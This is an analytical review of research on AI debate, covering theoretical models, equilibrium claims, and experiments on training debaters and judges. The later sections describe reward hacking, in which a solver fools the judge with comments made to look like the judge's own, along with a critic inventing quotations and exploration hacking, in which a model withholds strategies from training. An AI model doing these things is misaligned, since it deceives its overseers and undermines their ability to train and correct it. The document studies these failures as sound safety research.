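*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes two theoretical results from 2025 that appear to contradict each other, and argues that they apply to different situations.

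In the model by Choi and colleagues, each debater keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer at random in proportion to its counts. When it reads the others' answers, it adds one to the count of each answer it sees. Let S be the total of a debater's counts and p the share on the correct answer. If it reads N answers that are each correct with average probability q, its expected new share is

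(Sp + Nq) / (S + N).

This differs from p by N(q − p)/(S + N), so the expected change is zero if the others are on average as likely to be right as the debater. Such a process is called a *martingale*.

For example, suppose Alice has three counts on the right answer and two on a wrong one, and reads answers from two others who are each right 60% of the time. Her share rises to 5/7 if both are right, falls slightly to 4/7 if one is, and falls to 3/7 if neither is. These outcomes have probabilities of 36%, 48% and 16%, so her expected share stays at 3/5.

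Under the theorem's assumptions, debate leaves expected accuracy, the average over many debates, unchanged, but single debates can go very differently. If everyone also counts their own answer and starts with the same counts, they all keep the same counts. The process then works like an urn from which someone repeatedly draws balls, puts them back and adds more of the same colours. The proportions settle down in every run, but at a different level each time, even from the same starting point.

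The counting model doesn't fit Batra's results very well. Debaters whose counts settled at 70% for one answer would keep disagreeing, whereas nearly all the real groups became unanimous. Random copying does lead to unanimity without changing each copy's expected accuracy, but it loses the advantage of voting. If three copies are each independently right two thirds of the time, their majority is right 74% of the time. Once random copying makes them unanimous, their shared answer is right only 67% of the time. In Batra's experiment, debate did at least as well as the opening vote, so the revisions probably included some real correction.

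Hu and colleagues got a more favourable result by assuming that debaters draw better inferences from what they read. In their model, a hidden concept, such as the correct way to understand the problem, determines how likely each response is. Once the concept is known, a debater's next response doesn't depend on the question or on what anyone has said. Debaters use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the concept from each response. Suppose two wrong responses are each twice as likely under the false concept as under the true one, and one right response is eight times as likely under the true one. Starting from even odds, the combined evidence favours the true concept by 8 to 4, although a majority vote would favour the false one.

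Yoa and colleagues prove that if at least one response fits the true concept especially well, expected accuracy in the next round is strictly higher than it would be without any such response. Because this is a comparison with a worse set of responses, it doesn't by itself show that accuracy rises from one round to the next. If the right response in the example were only three times as likely under the true concept, the odds would be 3 to 4 and the debaters would lean towards the false one. Yoa and colleagues also prove that debate can beat the opening majority vote under additional conditions, which they call mild.

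The Bayesian model also becomes less convincing after the first exchange, because every response then reflects what everyone has read. Treating these responses as new evidence counts the same evidence again, which can make debaters very confident in whichever concept was slightly ahead.

The two models differ mainly in what they assume debaters can recognise. In the counting model, a brilliant argument and a bare guess each add one to the count, whereas in the Bayesian model a strong argument can outweigh several weak ones. Batra's finding that reasoning influences a copy more than a bare answer does is some evidence against pure counting. It would support the Bayesian model only if correct reasoning also persuaded more than incorrect reasoning.

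Yoa and colleagues propose breaking the symmetry that keeps expected accuracy constant. One model leads and consults another only when its own token probabilities suggest that it is unsure. Breaking the symmetry isn't enough to raise accuracy, because by the formula above, a debater gains on average when the others are more likely to be right than it is and loses when they are less likely to be. Their proof that consulting helps assumes that a correct response from a peer raises the leader's accuracy by at least a fixed amount, and that consulting does no harm when the peer has no correct response. They still have to show by experiment that real models meet these assumptions.

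### An equilibrium between sampling settings

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines payoffs, which a Nash equilibrium requires. Its system, ECON, replaces the exchange of arguments with a coordinating model. This model suggests a strategy for the question, several other models answer without seeing one another's responses, and the coordinator combines their answers. Each answering model has a small network attached that sets its *temperature*, which controls how random the wording is, and a penalty for repetition. The language models themselves don't change during training.

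These two numbers are the moves in the game. The reward for an answering model combines how similar its response is to the coordinator's final output, how well it does on the task, and how much it contributes to the group.

The equilibrium is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, which extends Nash's idea to players with private information. Each player has a plan for what to do given any information it might have. At equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its plan, given the others' plans and its beliefs about what they know. In ECON, a player's private information is its own history of settings and observations.

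Xie and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists using Glicksberg's theorem, which extends Nash's result to games with infinitely many possible moves. They require that the set of plans is closed and bounded, that payoffs have no jumps, and that each player's payoff has no separate peaks as its own move varies. They say the design of the rewards guarantees the last condition, but this isn't obvious, since a model might do well at low and high temperatures but badly in between. They also treat the set of all plans as *compact*, the technical version of closed and bounded. That works if there are finitely many possible histories, but it doesn't follow in general if there are infinitely many.

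The claim that training reaches the equilibrium depends on stronger assumptions. Each network learns to predict its future rewards, and the proof assumes that learning stops only when those predictions are exactly right. It then concludes that each player is making a best response to the others. But all the players learn at once, so each one's rewards change as the others change their settings. Best responses can cycle for this reason, so the difficult part is proving that each player's learning converges, which the proof assumes.

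They also bound the total regret of N players over T steps by a multiple of N√T, so regret per step shrinks towards zero. They get this bound by assuming that each player's prediction error and distance from best play at step t are at most a constant divided by √t. Adding these up over T steps gives a multiple of √T, so most of the result comes from the assumption about how fast the players improve.

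ECON scored 11.2% higher on average than other multi-model methods on six benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the system was at an equilibrium. An equilibrium also wouldn't determine the models' answer. Two groups with the same equilibrium settings could produce different answers, because the settings control only how the models pick their words. There may also be more than one equilibrium, since Glicksberg's theorem guarantees only that at least one exists.

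### Restarting from the same answers

The most direct way to test whether the same opening responses can lead to different end points would be to save a set of them, restart the revisions from it many times, and count the different endings. Changing only the random seed between runs would show the effect of chance. To test the effect of order by changing who speaks first, the models would have to take turns, whereas in Du's procedure they all revise at once. The papers on the experiments above don't report such a test.

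Pokharel and Dantu ran each diagnosis with three random seeds, but the copies produced new opening answers in each run, so the runs don't show whether the same opening answers can lead to different outcomes. Shen and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next word, so restarting a debate from the same answers would not measure the effect of chance. In Batra's experiment, about a quarter of the 2–1 splits that became unanimous ended on an answer other than the opening majority's. These splits came from different questions, however, so the openings that led to the majority's answer may have differed from those that didn't.

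Qian's experiment comes closest. It starts several debates on a question from the same opening answers, then varies which models reply or what instructions they get about tone. A model can end two of these branches on different options only if it abandoned its opening answer in at least one of them. Models abandoned their opening answers in 3% to 8% of cases, depending on the group, so the final options can differ in at most about 7% to 16% of pairs of branches.

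In a further test on the mixed groups, Qian reused recorded debates up to a certain turn and then secretly told one model to oppose what it had just read. The model that received the opposing message changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the debate continued naturally. A single opposing message therefore made little difference, but these debates stopped after that one reply, so the test doesn't show where a longer argument would have ended.

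A proper test would need a fair number of restarts. If an alternative ending has a 20% chance, ten restarts will miss it 11% of the time and twenty will miss it 1% of the time. The test would also need restarts in which the copies reflect without debating, since some answers would change anyway. It would have to save the opening arguments as well as the opening answers, because new arguments for the same answers could lead the debate to a different ending.

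## Experiments that play or train judged debates towards equilibrium

The language models in the previous section exchanged answers without a judge, so they had no payoffs to maximise. When a judge names a winner, each debater has a payoff, and researchers can search for the best replies or train debaters to find them.

### Searching for the best moves

Irving and colleagues used search in their 2018 debates about handwritten digits. They first trained the judge to recognise a digit from a few random pixels of its strokes. On its own, the judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then froze the judge and had an honest debater and a liar take turns revealing pixels.

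The debaters chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. They did not learn from experience. The game is small enough for 10,000 tries per move to come fairly close to optimal play. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but not whether training would find such play. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would be honest.

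When the liar had to commit to a digit, Irving and colleagues tried all nine false digits for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest side still won much more often than when the liar could adapt its lie. Being able to adapt helped the liar most when the liar revealed the last pixel.

| Pixels | First to reveal | Honest wins, liar commits | Honest wins, liar adapts |
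|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest side | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 6 | Honest side | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |

Irving and colleagues assigned the sides, but their results also suggest what debaters would do if they could choose their answers. They point out that the second player can copy any winning plan of the first by ignoring the latest pixel. So if the honest side wins on an image when it goes first, it should also win when it goes second. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest side wins on about 87% of the images when it goes first. On those images the true digit beats every other answer in either order, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to name it. On the rest, at least one lie wins when the liar goes last, and the debaters may have no reason to prefer the truth.

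Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke. An honest debater could have refuted a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a line, but the rules didn't allow it.

### Self-play and forgetting

Nobody can search debates in ordinary language this thoroughly, so the debaters have to learn from practice. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, and the training algorithm then raises the probability of the statements that won. Each update is a small step towards a best response to the current opponent. But the opponent is changing too, so Alice may be adapting to an earlier version of Bob. This process can cycle, as in the theory of best responses. Irving and colleagues feared one such cycle, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and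 the debaters relapse into lying.

A pool of past opponents can help prevent this. Suppose a debater who can expose lies scores 1 against a liar, a debater who can't scores −1, and the ability makes no difference against an honest opponent. If every opponent is honest, training doesn't reward keeping the ability. If one debate in ten is against an old version that lies, the ability raises the debater's average score by 0.2. Like fictitious play, a pool makes debaters respond to an opponent's history as well as its latest behaviour. But it protects only against the kinds of lies that past versions told. Irving and colleagues note that a pool doesn't always work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used one, but later versions didn't.

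Even stable training would only come close to an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near an honest equilibrium might sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge. They acknowledged that they had no solid argument for this.

### From a local equilibrium to a global one

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One of its main claims is that training has reached an approximate *global equilibrium*, in which neither debater could gain much by any change to its policy, the whole way of debating that its weights determine.

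Ordinary training may stop at a *local equilibrium*, where small changes don't help but a large one might. Suppose Alice wins 60% of her debates by making confident assertions. She would win 90% with complete proofs, but only 40% with half-finished ones. If she improves in small steps, she may never get from assertions to proofs.

The argument that training has reached a global equilibrium needs several kinds of evidence.

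| What the developer must show | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium | A mathematical proof | A proof for the protocol actually used |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | More training brings little extra reward, and the outputs look reasonable | A test for larger changes |
| Training can find a global equilibrium in a realistic time | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table | A result for language models and their usual training methods |
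| The main danger is that a model avoids trying rewarding strategies | None, because the claim is mostly a hunch | Evidence against other ways of getting stuck |
| The model has not avoided them | "Exploration guarantees" | A reliable way to obtain them |

The danger in the last two rows is called *exploration hacking*. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could prevent training from reinforcing a strategy by never using it. For example, Alice might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training could also get stuck by accident, and the safety case sketch has no good evidence against this.

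One of its ideas for testing exploration is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. This is also a fairly direct test for equilibrium, because Bob is being trained to find a better reply to what Alice does. The test can fail if Bob's training gets stuck too. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and compare the best one's reward with that of the trained debater's usual answer. If the best one earns much more, training has probably missed something.

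### Prover-estimator debate

The sketch concerns prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses the claim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat the procedure with that claim until they reach one simple enough to check.

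This protocol is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In an older protocol, Bob would have to point to the false claim and would usually fail. Here he can give each claim a probability of 99%. Alice can't take advantage of his one mistake because she doesn't know where it is either.

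The protocol also requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true is not stable. If each has an independent 99% chance, there is only a 37% chance that they are all true. According to the safety case sketch, the protocol gives no answer in such cases, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

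In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) summarise the protocol's guarantees. A prover can expect a positive reward for making correct claims and supporting them with stable arguments, and a negative reward for making false claims if the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated (meaning, for example, that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true). These guarantees assume that the estimator is already playing a best response to the prover. They describe the incentives at equilibrium but don't establish whether training reaches it.

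Guan and Hou trained both debaters on debates about multiple-choice questions, which were based on passages several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, but had separate weights. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims several times and took a majority vote.

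After each round of debates, training adjusted the estimator to lower its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Every fifth round, reinforcement learning adjusted the prover, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. Training ran for at most 100 rounds, so the prover had at most 20 updates.

Neither debater improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions of Llama with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one completed only 120 rounds in four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, and the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support.

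Guan and Hou conclude that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies and uninformative equilibria, but their data don't establish this. The trained prover's outputs hardly differed from those of the original model, which could mean either that it had nothing to gain by changing or that training failed to find a better strategy. The second seems more likely, because if an estimator assigns 50% to every claim, a prover could expose its mistake by choosing any claim that is clearly true. Guan and Hou report no search for better replies and no repeated runs.

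They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts probably contributed. They didn't test obfuscated arguments specifically. The experiment shows that a flat reward curve is weak evidence of equilibrium, since rewards also stay flat when debaters learn almost nothing. The safety case sketch would also require the outputs to look reasonable, and the outputs in this experiment would probably have failed that check.

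### Training a solver and a critic together

Earlier work on trained debaters focused on the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Their debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show which answers they would have settled on.

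In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let one debater, Alice, choose her own answer to a difficult maths problem. The other debater, Bob, criticises her solution. One Gemini model plays both roles. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stays the same throughout training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The comparison runs leave out Bob, so Alice only has to convince the judge.

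Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

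The two-point gain is small, and the reported confidence in it is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more, because without the correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

#### Had the debaters stopped improving?

A steady win rate doesn't show that debaters have stopped changing, since both may be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved versions of the model during training and had each version of Alice debate versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later, 5% of training apart. Later versions of Alice tended to do better against the same Bob for roughly the first 40% of training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there were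 no clear cycles.

This is some evidence against a fast cycle. If the debaters were cycling as in the three-holiday example, each new version would beat the opponent's previous version. The test is less informative about slow cycles and forgetting. Late in training, Alice may no longer know how to answer something Bob did early on, and only a debate between the late Alice and the early Bob would reveal this. There may also be a better reply that neither side has tried.

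Training Bob further to beat a frozen Alice would be a stronger test. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob against a frozen Alice, but for a different purpose. When they rewarded him for judging correctly whether her answer was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So a debater may be able to recognise the truth but still gain little by arguing for it.

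#### Different starts and repeated runs

Some runs started the same model with different instructions. Most versions of Bob were instructed to confirm correct solutions, and one to give the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, Bob looked for minor faults in either case. In another experiment, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers. She began with much lower accuracy but reached a similar peak, probably because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

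The rewards therefore seem to have mattered more than the initial instructions. But the underlying model was the same each time, and Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. They also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first. With this judge, Bob learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotations, even when his instructions didn't tell him to mislead. Telling him to mislead made the judge's verdicts worse, and training didn't correct this, although Alice's accuracy still improved.

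The main comparison includes four debate runs from the same initial model. Their training curves and peak accuracies were similar, and they varied about as much as three runs without Bob that differed only in their random seeds. The debate runs weren't exact repeats, because three had different word limits for Bob and one had different instructions. Runs with similar accuracy may also reach different answers. If two runs are each right on 75% of the problems, they may both be right on as few as half.

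#### Changing the game to get a useful result

The word limits were essential. In early experiments without them, Bob's critiques became much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. This could well be an equilibrium, since Bob has no reason to write less and Alice loses whether her answer is right or wrong. The verdict then doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but may have stopped him from explaining subtle errors.

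They could tell that the limits helped because they knew the correct answers. Without a known answer, it would be much harder to tell whether a new rule made the debate more accurate or just helped one side.

However, answers can improve even when the judge's verdicts are poor. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, but the solver's accuracy still rose. Even if the judge rejects most solutions, it may accept correct ones more often than wrong ones, and that difference can be enough to train the solver.

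### Does the critic have to improve too?

The research group Arcadia Alignment returned to search in 2026 as a less compute-intensive way to study debate training. For each question, a language model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. In some experiments, the first model also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers could then search this fixed set for each side's best moves, much as tree search had done with pixels.

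The best solution to submit can depend on how good the critic is. Suppose that three critiques leave the judge's confidence in solution X at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and its confidence in solution Y at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. X does better against a random critique, with an average of 0.63 compared with 0.57, but Y does better against the most damaging critique, with 0.5 compared with 0.2.

The main tests used 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. But choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of a random one had no clear effect on accuracy in any of the three areas. Arcadia Alignment cautions that its method can't detect small effects.

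Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train both sides together, because in their preliminary experiments critics that didn't learn during training worked no better than having no critic. The results may differ because choosing the best of a few solutions tests a critic much less severely than a full training run does. A model in training can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit this on every question, whereas Arcadia Alignment's search treats each question separately. A fixed critic might therefore work well enough at first but fail once the solver has adapted to it.
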